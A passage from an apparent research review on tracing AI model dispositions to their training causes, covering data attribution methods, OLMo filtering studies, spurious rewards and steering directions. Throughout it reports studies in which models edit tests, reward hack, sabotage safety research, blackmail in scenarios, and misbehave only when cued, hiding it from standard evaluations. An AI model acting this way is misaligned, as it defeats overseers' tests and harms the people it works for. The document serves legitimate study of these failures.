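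Logged rewards or a checkpoint from before reinforcement learning would settle this question, but the final rates from counterfactual runs would not. The view that only changed runs establish a cause is therefore too strict if it treats the training record as just a list of things to change. The difference hardly matters for repairs, though, because the developer has to fix both the demonstrations and the grader.

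### Reinforcement learning

Removing a demonstration leaves the other demonstrations unchanged. In reinforcement learning, however, an agent trains on its own attempts, so earlier updates affect its later data. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) describes this as a circular dependency between data and model. Removing one environment can therefore change every later attempt, including those in other environments.

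Suppose an agent edits tests in 2% of its attempts, and one update raises this to 10%. The chance that the next group of eight attempts contains at least one edit rises from 15% to 57%. If a developer deletes that update but keeps the logged attempts that followed, training will still reward edits that the agent probably wouldn't have made without the update.

Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, calls this procedure replay and compares it with an intervention, in which the changed agent collects new data. For a small change in how strongly the agent learns from one attempt,

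effect of the intervention = average effect in replay + effect of the shift in later data.

Rege proves that replay alone cannot generally reveal the effect of an intervention, because replay keeps the later data fixed. Two environments can give the same results in every possible replay and still differ in how a change in the agent alters the later data. He also proves that the effect measured by replay and the intervention's actual effect can have opposite signs, even in a game with two rounds and two choices. He explains that an early failure can push a learner towards better choices. Replay misses this benefit, so it can make the early failure look harmful.

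The gap is small when the learning rate is low and the probabilities of the agent's choices stay well away from 0 and 1. A habit that starts out very rare fails the second condition, so replay may be least reliable for the kind of habit an auditor wants to explain.

Logged data can be enough if the agent affects later data only through its own actions, and the tasks and rewards otherwise follow the same rules. Someone who knows the update rule and the probability of each logged action can then reweight the log, giving more weight to sequences that the changed agent would be more likely to produce. This works only for sequences that the original agent could have produced, and it may be impractical for long runs. If the changed agent is half as likely to make each of 20 logged attempts, the whole sequence gets a weight of about one millionth. Rege also shows that the method fails if tasks or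 rewards depend on the agent's internal state in an unknown way.

Methods that need less compute than retraining usually address a narrower question. *A Snapshot of Influence* rejects repeated retraining because it takes too much compute, and estimates the effect of recent attempts on a nearby checkpoint. *RL-IF* (2026) criticizes such methods for covering only part of an attempt's influence, and defines the effect of leaving out training data over many rounds.

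### Full reruns and branches

A full rerun starts from random weights. A developer can repeat it with many seeds to estimate a component's average effect across models trained with the recipe. This requires all the data, environments, reward code and settings.

A branch starts from a saved checkpoint and continues training with one component changed. It estimates the component's effect from that point on, given what the model had already learned. The developer needs the checkpoint and everything that went into the later training. If the branch begins in the middle of a stage, the developer also needs the optimizer's running totals and the position in the data. Rege's intervention is a branch because it keeps everything up to one attempt and lets the rest of training change.

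The choice of checkpoint can change the answer. In the invented two-by-two example, suppose the developer branches after the contaminated demonstrations and trains one branch with each grader. The shares will be about 0.90 and 0.88, so the bug looks unimportant. If the developer instead branches before the demonstrations and uses clean ones, the shares will be 0.88 and 0.05. Both results are correct for their starting points. A branch cannot undo what the model learned before the checkpoint.

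Ten branches from one checkpoint also do not replace ten full reruns, because they share the same training up to the checkpoint and show only how much chance matters after it. If an unusual seed had already made the model prone to cheating, every branch starts with that tendency. This helps an auditor studying that particular model, but it can mislead a developer who wants to know whether the recipe is safe to use again.

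Branches are attractive because they take much less compute than full reruns. For Tice and colleagues' models, a branch from the end of pretraining would process less than 1% as many tokens. Khalifa and colleagues' experiments were also branches, since they started from finished models instead of repeating pretraining. Their conclusion about the demonstrations therefore depends on the starting model, and it did not hold for Llama3.1-8B.

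### Influence functions

Training data attribution methods try to predict the result of retraining without doing it. They score training examples by their estimated effect on a measurement, such as the probability a model gives to a particular reply. Most rely on gradually changing an example's importance, a multiplier on its loss that is 1 in normal training and 0 if the developer removes the example.

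An influence function estimates how removing an example z from a dataset of N examples changes f:

change in f ≈ (1/N) · ∇f(w)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, w).

Here w is the final weights, ∇L(z, w) is the gradient of the loss on z, and ∇f(w) is the direction in which f rises fastest. H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the gradient of the average loss changes as the weights change. Its inverse converts the loss gradient on z into an estimate of how the weights would shift if z were left out of training.

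For example, suppose the one-weight model from earlier trains on 300 examples that all have the input 1. A hundred have the answer 1, a hundred have 2 and a hundred have 3. The best weight is the average, 2, and H is 1. At this weight, an example with the answer 3 has gradient 2 − 3 = −1, so the formula predicts that removing it will change the weight by −1/300, or −0.00333. The true change is −0.00334. If the developer removes all hundred examples with the answer 3, the predictions add up to −0.33, but the weight falls by 0.5.

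The formula is therefore accurate for small changes around the final weights but can be badly wrong for large ones. It also assumes that training has reached a single best solution. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) points out that this is unrealistic for neural networks. The formula also can't account for when an example appeared in training. If training had two stages, it treats the final weights as optimal for both datasets together, although the model may have forgotten much of the first.

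An influence function can be computed from only the final weights and the training examples. An auditor with only the weights could not compute it, because the formula contains the gradient for each training example.

### Methods that follow the training path

Other methods trace how a small change at one step would have passed through all the later steps. In the simplest case, each later step multiplies the change by

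1 − (step size × curvature),

where curvature is the one-dimensional version of H. With a step size of 0.1 and a curvature of 1, only 0.5% of the change remains after 50 steps. With a curvature of 0.01, 95% remains. Training thus quickly forgets changes in some directions of the weights and preserves them in others.

Following every training step exactly requires the weights at each step, and the largest model Bae and colleagues knew of where this had been done had only 300,000 weights. Their own method, SOURCE, divides training into a few segments and uses an average gradient and an average Hessian for each. They usually used six checkpoints in three segments. Using the method requires knowing which stage of training used an example, but not the exact step. SOURCE estimates the average effect over different random choices of batches.

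Researchers tested SOURCE by retraining models on 100 random subsets of the data, up to 100 times per subset with different seeds. They measured the rank correlation between the predicted and actual results, which is 1 if the predicted order of the subsets is right and about 0 if it is random. With a single original model, SOURCE beat four other methods, including influence functions, on tasks that ranged from digit recognition to language modelling with a GPT-2 of about 120 million weights. It also did well when a model had stopped training early or had learned from two datasets in turn. All the methods did much worse at predicting the effect of removing one example.

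Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, calculate the exact derivative through the whole training run. They fix the starting weights, the order of the data and every other random choice, so the prediction is about one particular model rather than the average over many seeds. Their program works backwards from the final measurement and adds up each example's contribution at every step. It saves only some checkpoints and recreates the states between them by repeating the steps since the last one (*GUILD*, 2026).

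Ilyas and Engstrom predicted the losses of image classifiers retrained without random subsets of 1% of the training data. Their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the actual losses, compared with about 0.25 for earlier methods. When they fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion weights, using LoRA, the correlation was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing. Agreement fell as they removed more data, up to 20%, because the method extrapolates linearly from the original run.

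| Method | Agreement with retraining | Records needed besides the final weights |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | Usually weak in Ilyas and Engstrom's tests | Training examples |
| Bae and colleagues | Better than influence functions on most tasks | Several checkpoints, training examples by stage, step sizes |
| Ilyas and Engstrom | 0.96 to 0.97 with 1% of the data removed | Starting state, every batch in order, all settings, code that repeats the run exactly |

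Ilyas and Engstrom's result counts against the claim that only changed training runs can support a causal statement. Someone with complete records can predict the effect of a small change in the data almost perfectly without retraining. But establishing this accuracy required comparing the predictions with the results of real retraining.

A method that accurately predicts the effect of removing random data may also be less accurate about the cause of a disposition. A random 1% of the data contains examples of many kinds, and removing it barely changes the model. The cheating demonstrations made up a similarly small share of Khalifa and colleagues' data, but removing them almost eliminated the cheating, and a linear approximation may not predict such a large change.

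Overdetermination makes this worse. If a faulty grader and contaminated demonstrations are each enough to produce the habit, slightly reducing the influence of either may hardly affect it. Both would get low scores, and adding those scores would still not reveal the large effect of removing both. The method would correctly predict the effects of small changes but still lead the developer to rule out both causes.

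The exact method also requires smooth training, meaning that small changes in how much each example counts have predictable effects, and ordinary training often isn't smooth. Starting with a few hundred ordinary steps can fix this, but the method then can't score the examples used in those steps. Explaining the model's result on one test example also takes about three to five times as much computation as training the model. That calculation predicts how removing any of the training examples would change the result, and *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) aims to recover such calculations for many test examples together.

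### The cost for frontier models

The obvious objection to this view is that nobody can afford to rerun the full training of the largest models. A two-by-two design with ten seeds per combination takes 40 training runs, and a developer may have the budget for only one. Exact attribution is also too expensive, since even one calculation costs several times as much as the original training.

People who hold this view can reply that weaker evidence does not become stronger because an experiment would take a lot of computing. They can also point out that an auditor seldom needs a full rerun. If the possible causes are a grader and a set of demonstrations, the auditor can test both by starting new runs from the end of pretraining. How much computing this saves depends on how much the developer used for the later stages. A character learned in pretraining is harder to test, because the auditor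 would have to change the stage that uses the most computing.

Developers can also experiment on small proxy models, like those of Khalifa and colleagues and Tice and colleagues, which had at most about 8 billion weights. Such runs can show that a component is able to produce a disposition, whether two components depend on each other, and whether an attribution method finds a cause that the researchers planted. They also use little enough compute to be repeated with many seeds.

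Proxy runs on a small model cannot establish how often the disposition would appear in a much larger one, or even that the same training component would produce it there. A negative result is especially hard to interpret. Suppose a small model edits tests in 1 of 10,000 attempts and a large one in 1 of 100. Over 5,000 attempts, there is a 61% chance that the small model never edits a test, which would leave the faulty grader with no edits to reward. The large model would make about 50 edits even if its rate never rose. The developer might conclude from the small model's run that the faulty grader was harmless.

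The error can also go the other way. A small model may cheat because it cannot solve tasks that a larger one solves honestly. Differences other than size also matter, since only some of Khalifa and colleagues' models learned to cheat from the faulty grader alone.

Running the same experiment on proxies of several sizes would show whether the effect grows, shrinks or disappears with size, although the trend might not continue to the frontier model. A developer could then train branches from the frontier model's checkpoints to test the few components that seemed to matter in the proxies. If the branches and proxies gave different results, the branches would be better evidence about the frontier model because they start from its own weights.

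## Whether a disposition has one removable cause

A developer who can retrain a model still has to decide which data to remove. Two research teams filtered training data for OLMo, the Allen Institute for AI's openly documented family of language models. Filtering left most of the behaviours under study in place in OLMo 3, but it reduced a harmful behaviour in OLMo 2 by more than half.

### Seven habits of OLMo 3

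In 2026, Rosser and Lee tried to remove seven habits that OLMo 3 seemed to acquire in supervised fine-tuning. The habits were using bold type and other formatting, presenting both sides of a question, citing ethical frameworks, leaning liberal, leaning towards the Chinese government's positions, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. For each habit, they wrote 100 test questions and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score the answers.

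They started from a 7-billion-weight checkpoint that had been through mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. In OLMo 3 this stage covers 100 billion tokens of mathematics, code, instructions and worked reasoning. To save compute, they trained only a rank-64 LoRA adapter on about 25,000 documents, a 1% sample of the original fine-tuning data.

Rosser and Lee then ranked all the documents by how much they seemed to contribute to each habit, using several methods. In one, a language model read and scored the documents, and in another, a probe scored their activations. Other methods compared the change in activations on a document with the change on the test questions, or used EK-FAC, an approximation to influence functions. For each ranking, they removed the top 10% or 25%, retrained the adapter, and compared the result with that of removing the same number of random documents.

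Targeted removal generally did no better than random removal, except for refusal. Only about 0.2% of the documents combine "valid" with a word such as "feelings" or "concern", but removing the top-ranked 10% of documents did not make the model tell users any less often that their feelings were valid. Removing the documents chosen by one ranking seemed to make the model cite ethical frameworks less often. However, the retrained model behaved like the mid-training checkpoint on all the other habits too, so it had probably failed to become an assistant.

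The rankings could have been flawed. For example, the judge was told to look for indirect influence, which may have made it less sensitive to documents that plainly contain the habit. But Rosser and Lee also ran a test that needed no ranking. They deleted every double asterisk, the mark for bold type, from the training documents, and the share of answers with bold type did not fall.

They also tested the methods on a known cause. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Training on this mixture makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions, but training on the ordinary conversations alone does not. They then used each method to choose 6,000 examples to remove.

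| Removal method | Risky examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.72% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Comparison of activations | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0.00% |
| Known labels | 6,000 | 0.00% |

The judge and the probe can therefore find a cause when it consists of many recognizable examples. That is easier than finding the source of a mild political leaning in 25,000 mixed documents, so the control makes faulty rankings a less likely explanation but doesn't rule them out.

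### Diffuse teaching or an existing character

Rosser and Lee also fine-tuned the mid-training checkpoint on coding problems alone, and separately on reasoning and science problems alone. Most of the habits still appeared, although bold type and validating feelings were less prominent. Refusal did not increase. When the researchers mixed the coding problems with the quarter of the documents that ranked highest for refusal, refusal rose above the level in the model trained without the top 10%. The top-ranked documents therefore affected refusal both when they were removed and when they were added.

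They offer two explanations for the other habits. One is diffuse teaching, in which every document, even a coding problem, contributes a little, so no small group of documents matters much. The other is elicitation, in which the checkpoint had already learned an assistant character with these habits, and almost any fine-tuning on an assistant's replies brings it out.

Several results support elicitation. The mid-training checkpoint gave a usable assistant's answer to only 14.5% of the test questions, compared with 49% after the small fine-tuning, so part of the apparent difference in habits came from how often each model stayed on task. When Rosser and Lee started the checkpoint's reasoning with "Okay," or counted only usable answers, its scores moved closer to the fine-tuned model's on every habit except refusal, which the "Okay" did not increase. The gap disappeared for some habits but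 remained clear for bold type, validating feelings and refusal, the three that were also weaker after training on code.

Mid-training is a plausible source of the character because its data include Tulu 3, an earlier collection of assistant conversations that the developers reused for fine-tuning. Rosser and Lee therefore repeated some of the work on a checkpoint from before mid-training. It needed four times as much fine-tuning to act as a coherent assistant, and then had mostly the same habits. Filtering worked somewhat better on it, especially for the habit of validating feelings, and training on code alone reproduced the habits less fully. Both differences would be expected if a model with a less developed assistant character learns more from fine-tuning.

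Diffuse teaching remains possible because the coding solutions might carry traces of the habits of whatever model wrote them, and the coding-only run cannot distinguish that from elicitation. In another test, Rosser and Lee tracked the habit of presenting both sides as they removed more and more documents. The habit declined equally fast whether the judge picked the documents or they were picked at random. This fits either explanation, since less training also makes the assistant less consistent. Fine-tuning on code written by people could help separate the two, because that code should carry fewer traces of an assistant's habits.

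If the elicitation hypothesis is right, these habits may still have a removable cause, but it would be in mid-training or earlier, so a developer who searched only the fine-tuning data would not find it.

### A harmful behaviour of OLMo 2

In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) studied a later stage of training, in which a model learns from pairs of replies. Each pair answers one prompt, and training makes the preferred reply more probable relative to the rejected one. OLMo 2's developers had assembled 378,341 such pairs by collecting replies from 20 language models and having GPT-4o grade them. The reply with the highest grade became the preferred one.

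After this stage, the model complied with some harmful requests when they came with a harmless formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit. On 120 such requests, it gave harmful answers 7.63% of the time. The checkpoint from before the stage almost never gave harmful answers to them, and the later model usually refused when there was no formatting instruction.

To find the responsible pairs, Xiao and Aranguri ran the earlier checkpoint on a harmful reply and a harmless one to the same prompt and subtracted the average activations. They averaged this difference over 150 prompts to get a vector v_b for the behaviour. For each training pair they calculated the same kind of difference between the preferred and the rejected reply, v_d, and the score

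score = (v_b · v_d) / (‖v_b‖ ‖v_d‖).

The score is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite. In many of the highest-scoring pairs, the preferred reply complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. The automatic grading had apparently mislabelled them.

Xiao and Aranguri then changed the data and repeated the whole preference stage for the model with 7 billion weights.

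| Change to the data | Harmful answers, pairs with high scores | Harmful answers, random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Remove 30,000 pairs | 2.86% | 6.67% |
| Swap the labels of 30,000 pairs | 1.66% | 4.96% |

Removing the pairs lowered the rate by 63% from the original 7.63%, and swapping their labels lowered it by 78%. Swapping random labels also lowered the rate, by about a third, so the rate after targeted swaps was 67% lower than after random ones. Targeted swaps also reduced accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems from 72.5% to 68.2%, though random swaps reduced it almost as much. Removing pairs did not have this effect.

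The largest reduction came from removing every pair that involved the four source models most over-represented among the suspicious pairs. This lowered the rate by 85%, to 1.17%, when the researchers scored each pair by its best match with any of the 150 prompts. When they used the average vector to choose the four models, the rate fell by 69%, to 2.33%. Removing all pairs that involved a few source models thus worked about as well as removing individually chosen examples, or better.

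The OLMo teams used similar tools, including activations, gradients and language-model judges, so methods alone probably don't explain why their results differ. The results more likely differ because the OLMo 2 checkpoint almost never showed the behaviour until a recognizable group of mislabelled pairs taught it during preference training, whereas the OLMo 3 checkpoint already had most of the habits in some form. Refusal in OLMo 3 resembles the OLMo 2 case because it was hard to elicit before preference training, did not come from coding data, and was affected by filtering.

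Validating feelings fits this explanation less well. Rosser and Lee think fine-tuning did teach it, yet they could not filter it out. The experiments also differ in training type and scale, since one used a full preference stage and the other a small adapter. Xiao and Aranguri have not tested whether their method works for supervised fine-tuning.

An auditor with a checkpoint from before the suspected stage could check for elicitation without ranking any data. If the checkpoint already shows the disposition after a small nudge, or acquires it from unrelated training, filtering that stage's data is unlikely to remove the disposition.

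### Broad misbehaviour from different datasets

Filtering can also fail when several datasets each lead to the same disposition, a form of the overdetermination discussed earlier. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that follows training on a narrow kind of bad example. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original result from 2025, in which researchers fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

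Fine-tuning on bad examples from any of several subjects can produce broad misalignment. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports on models fine-tuned on narrow datasets about medicine, finance and sports. On 168 prompts outside these subjects, the models gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time, respectively. An auditor who measured a rate of 27% could not tell from the rate alone whether medical or sports data had caused it. Other evidence might help, such as the traces of a narrow training subject that Minder and colleagues found in activations. Researchers have also looked for internal directions that models trained on different subjects share.

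A disposition need not come from a small group of examples, even within one dataset. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an OLMo 3 model with 7 billion weights on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, and about 45% of its answers were then misaligned. They removed a fifth of the examples and retrained, using 12 combinations of starting values and data order for each condition. Removing random examples barely changed the rate. Removing those with the highest influence scores lowered it to about 40%, and removing those with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%.

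Some examples therefore mattered more than others, but they were largely interchangeable. Training on a random 5% of the data, about 300 examples, produced roughly the same rate as training on the full dataset. Removing the whole dataset can thus remove the disposition even though removing any fifth of it does not. Which examples mattered most also depended on the model. Influence scores from one model helped filter the data for another, but not as well as the second model's own scores.

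The same bad data may also have no visible effect. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six models fine-tuned from two base models on risky financial advice, extreme sports and bad medical advice. Half of each dataset was ordinary conversation. Only one of the six models, Qwen3-8B trained on the financial advice, showed significant emergent misalignment, at 18%. Rosser and Lee mixed financial advice and conversations from similar sources in equal parts and got 18.72%. The effect of the bad examples therefore depends on their subject, the rest of the data and the base model.

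### Better scores from random rewards

In reinforcement learning, even the reward function can matter less than expected. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, with randomly assigned rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points with rewards for correct answers.

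This is surprising because random rewards favour no answer over another, so the multipliers A_i should cancel out on average. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, a rule that stops training from changing a token's probability too far in one update. Suppose the limit is 20% in either direction. A token with probability 0.9 then has a lower limit of 0.72 and an upper limit of 1.08, which no probability can reach. Clipping therefore stops some decreases for this token but no increases, so random updates tend to raise its probability. For a token with probability 0.01, both limits can take effect. Training on random rewards can therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do.

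Qwen2.5-Math-7B already tended to reason by writing out code, although it could not run any. Training it with uninformative rewards raised the share of its answers that did so from 65% to over 90%. The same rewards often did not improve Llama 3 or OLMo 2. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) also found that random rewards and rewards for wrong answers both raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, but barely changed Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score or lowered it.

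Researchers disagree about the reason. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on faulty graders, gives two alternatives to the clipping explanation. One is that the model had seen the test problems in pretraining. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B, and the gains from random rewards largely vanished on newer competition problems. The other is that strong models in general improve under such training. The clipping effect looks too small to explain the gains, and some models outside the Qwen family also improve. The review leaves the question open because the experiments differ in prompts, clipping and models.

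In all three explanations, much of the cause lies in the starting model. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) tested this by giving two starting models the same attempts and the same random rewards. One model changed more than the other, so the rewards did not cause the difference.

Better scores do not prove that the rewards were sound. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that on LiveMathBench, another set of problems, performance improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. An auditor could not identify the grader even from a list of those questions. Similarly, if the base model of an agent that edits tests already edited them often, a grader whose rewards had nothing to do with the edits might still have strengthened the habit. This is speculative, since these experiments concern mathematics.

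### One exploit with several outcomes

A single fault in training can also have different effects. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models trained on coding environments with exploitable graders misbehaved more broadly. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. But when the training prompt described reward hacking as acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, the models still cheated but did not become broadly misaligned.

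Jose and Stastny built an open version of the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Their environment had 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, which the model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing the expected outputs into its code. The prompt included hints about these exploits. The researchers measured broad misbehaviour with ten scores, two of them from scenarios where the model could blackmail someone or frame a colleague.

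Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned, while models trained in a repaired version of the environment did not. With the inoculation prompt, models that cheated scored about the same as models that had never learned to. Learning to cheat was therefore necessary but not sufficient for the broad misbehaviour in this set-up. A developer could have prevented the broad misbehaviour by repairing the grader or by adding a sentence to the prompt, though with the added sentence the models would still have cheated.

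Jose and Stastny also tried inoculating the model earlier, by training it before reinforcement learning on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model came to describe reward hacking favourably, even when challenged, but after learning to cheat it was more misaligned than models trained without the documents. The average misalignment score for each run ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 with the documents and from 0.25 to 0.36 without them.

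A difference in the amount of cheating probably does not explain this. The cheating models in both groups ended up cheating in nearly every attempt, and once that happens, rewards no longer differ between attempts and training stops changing the weights. Part of the difference predated reinforcement learning, because the documents alone made the model behave worse in the blackmail scenario. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents also strengthened an existing association between reward hacking and bad behaviour. An auditor who read the documents would probably have predicted the opposite effect.

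Another experiment used documents that linked reward hacking to consequentialism, the view that an act's outcomes determine whether it is right. Neither the documents nor the training on exploits alone made the model much more likely to make consequentialist arguments, but the two together did.

These results come from one model and one environment, and replications disagree. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompts, though they acknowledge that low rates of misbehaviour and wide error bars make it hard to draw conclusions from that part of their work.

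### The design of the environment

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) varied both the model and the environment. They trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights to please simulated users. Half the users responded well to harmful encouragement or flattery, and the other half preferred sound advice. They measured how much more harmfully each model treated the first group than the second, and compared this gap with the model's size.

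When models learned from users who reward bad advice, the relationship between size and harm depended on the setting. Larger models were less harmful when acting as therapists (rank correlation between size and harm of −0.84), but more harmful when acting as a general chatbot giving advice about similar temptations (+0.81) and when answering political questions (+0.72).

Eshuijs and colleagues then changed the general chatbot's environment step by step. Telling the model that it was a therapist was enough to remove the correlation between model size and harm. To get close to the negative correlation, they also had to describe vulnerable users explicitly and remove differences in how the two groups wrote. Larger models seem to respond better to an explicit warning, but they also seem better at noticing from a user's writing style that the user wants approval.

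The models' earlier training also mattered. In the therapist environment, two 7-billion-weight models without safety training became about as harmful as the smallest chat models, while 7-billion-weight chat models showed little or no harm. Safety training makes harmful replies rarer, so reinforcement learning has fewer of them to strengthen. But a model's harmfulness before reinforcement learning was a poor predictor of its harmfulness afterward.

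This matters for developers who rely on small proxy models, because a trend with model size in one environment may reverse in another with the same kind of fault.

### Behaviour that only seems to be gone

All these experiments change the training and then measure the disposition, but the measurement can miss a disposition that appears only under certain conditions. Dubiński and colleagues describe one form of this, which they call "conditional misalignment". Their models behaved well on standard questions but misbehaved when a prompt contained something resembling the bad training data.

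In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, such as how to make quick money. When they asked how to make quick money in the maritime industry, 4.3% of the answers were misaligned, and when they asked about boredom on a fishing trip, 8.7% were.

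They found the same pattern after three measures used against emergent misalignment: adding good data, training on good data afterwards, and presenting the bad behaviour as legitimate.

| Training | Cue in the test | Misaligned answers without the cue | Misaligned answers with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary conversation | Instruction to answer as a Python string | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
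| GPT-4o on insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary conversations | Same instruction | Near zero | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users requested for teaching | Statement that the answer is for a class | Near zero | 7.1% |

The measures often helped somewhat, and the later training on ordinary conversations removed nearly all the misbehaviour, even with the cue. But a developer who used only standard questions would have concluded that the first model was not misaligned, even though more than a fifth of its answers were misaligned with the cue.

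Inoculation prompts can become cues themselves. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a prompt that called the model a malicious assistant. Afterward, even a harmless prompt asking the model to seek the truth brought out misaligned answers, though the same prompt did not do so in the original model. The effect was weaker when the model learned from its own replies, as in reinforcement learning, but did not always disappear. These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether Jose and Stastny's inoculated models would react the same way.

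Khalifa and colleagues saw a similar split in their arithmetic puzzles. During training, they added a sentence to the prompt saying that the test would pass. Two models cheated nearly every time with the sentence in the prompt and almost never without it. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had not deeply internalized the behaviour. An auditor who never tried the sentence would probably have missed the cheating.

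The trap also affects removal experiments. In Rosser and Lee's control, the judge left 163 examples of risky financial advice among the remaining 6,000 (2.7%), and the retrained model gave no misaligned answers to the test questions. Dubiński and colleagues found that training data containing 5% insecure code was enough to cause misbehaviour with the right cue. The model in the control might therefore still have misbehaved on prompts closer to the financial data.

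To test for this, a developer who removes a suspected cause should include prompts that resemble the removed material. For the agent that edits tests, they could copy the file layout and the wording of the tasks from the environment with the faulty grader.

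## What weight inspection alone can show about a cause

An auditor who has only an agent's final weights can still run the agent on any task, read its activations, change them while it works, and fine-tune copies of it. These experiments can identify the mechanism that makes the agent edit tests, but what in training produced that mechanism is a separate question. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that most research on model internals studies which computations a model performs and neglects why they developed.

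### Mechanism and origin

A common experiment starts with a direction, a list with one number for each activation in a layer. To find one, researchers can subtract the average activations in honest attempts from those in attempts that cheat, then scale the result to length 1. For activations a and direction v,

ablation replaces a with a − (a · v)v

steering replaces a with a + cv, where c sets the strength.

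With a = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), ablation gives (0, 4) and steering with c = 2 gives (5, 4). Suppose an agent edits tests in 30% of its attempts. Ablating a chosen direction lowers the rate to 2%, steering along the same direction raises it to 80%, and ablating random directions doesn't change it. The auditor then has good evidence that the agent uses the chosen direction when it edits tests.

Comparing a model with and without the direction supports a causal claim about the running model, but not about its training, because both versions have the same training history. The mechanism could still be a clue to how the disposition arose if different causes tend to produce different mechanisms. Research on emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow bad training, suggests that different causes often produce similar mechanisms.

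### Similar directions from different data

In 2025, Soligo and colleagues computed a direction from the difference between a model's activations on misaligned and on well-behaved replies. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) explains that steering an aligned model along this direction made it misaligned, and that ablating the direction from many different misaligned models made them more aligned. If the same direction affects alignment in models trained on different data, finding it does not reveal which data a developer used.

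*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* tests whether the similarity extends to attention heads, the units that move information between tokens. Its three models were fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one each on bad medical, financial and sports advice. The researchers computed a misalignment direction for each model from 50 pairs of replies. They copied the output of one head at a time from each fine-tuned model into the base model and measured how far the activations moved in that direction. Three of the 368 heads they tried ranked in the top five for all three models.

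To check that the top five heads affected behaviour, they gave those heads the base model's outputs while the fine-tuned model wrote its answers.

| Advice in training | Misaligned answers, unchanged model | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable. Moving their outputs from one misaligned model to another restored an average of 59% to 119% of the effect that the second model's own heads had on its preference for misaligned replies. The tests used only nine prompts, and models built from different base models might be less alike.

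The similarity may come from the common base. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for the mechanism in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the model on identical replies after two prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful, and recorded how the activations differed. The main directions of difference were similar across four unrelated subjects. Blocking them throughout fine-tuning on harmful data lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding them to the original model, without any fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

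On this evidence, the harmful data activated a mechanism that was already there. Some earlier training, then, built the mechanism, and later training brought it out. Nadaf leaves open which earlier training built it, because the starting model had already gone through instruction training. The results come from a single model. Blocking the directions also stopped that model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the procedure may have removed more than the mechanism for broad misalignment.

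Nadaf also ablated the directions in an already misaligned model, which removed only 36% of the misbehaviour. An auditor who relied on that test would have underestimated how much the disposition depended on these directions when it formed.

Reward hacking may also draw on existing directions. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) compares a model before reinforcement learning with two later versions, one of which could cheat on its coding tasks. In both later versions, the directions for three concepts, including shortcuts, had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the originals, where 1 means identical. An auditor therefore could not identify the cheating model from the shortcut direction itself, though how strongly each model activates it during an attempt might help.

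Wang and colleagues found differences as well as similarities. They compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code, using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, and it became more active in every misaligned model. Steering GPT-4o towards this feature produced misaligned answers, and steering the misaligned models away from it led to fewer such answers.

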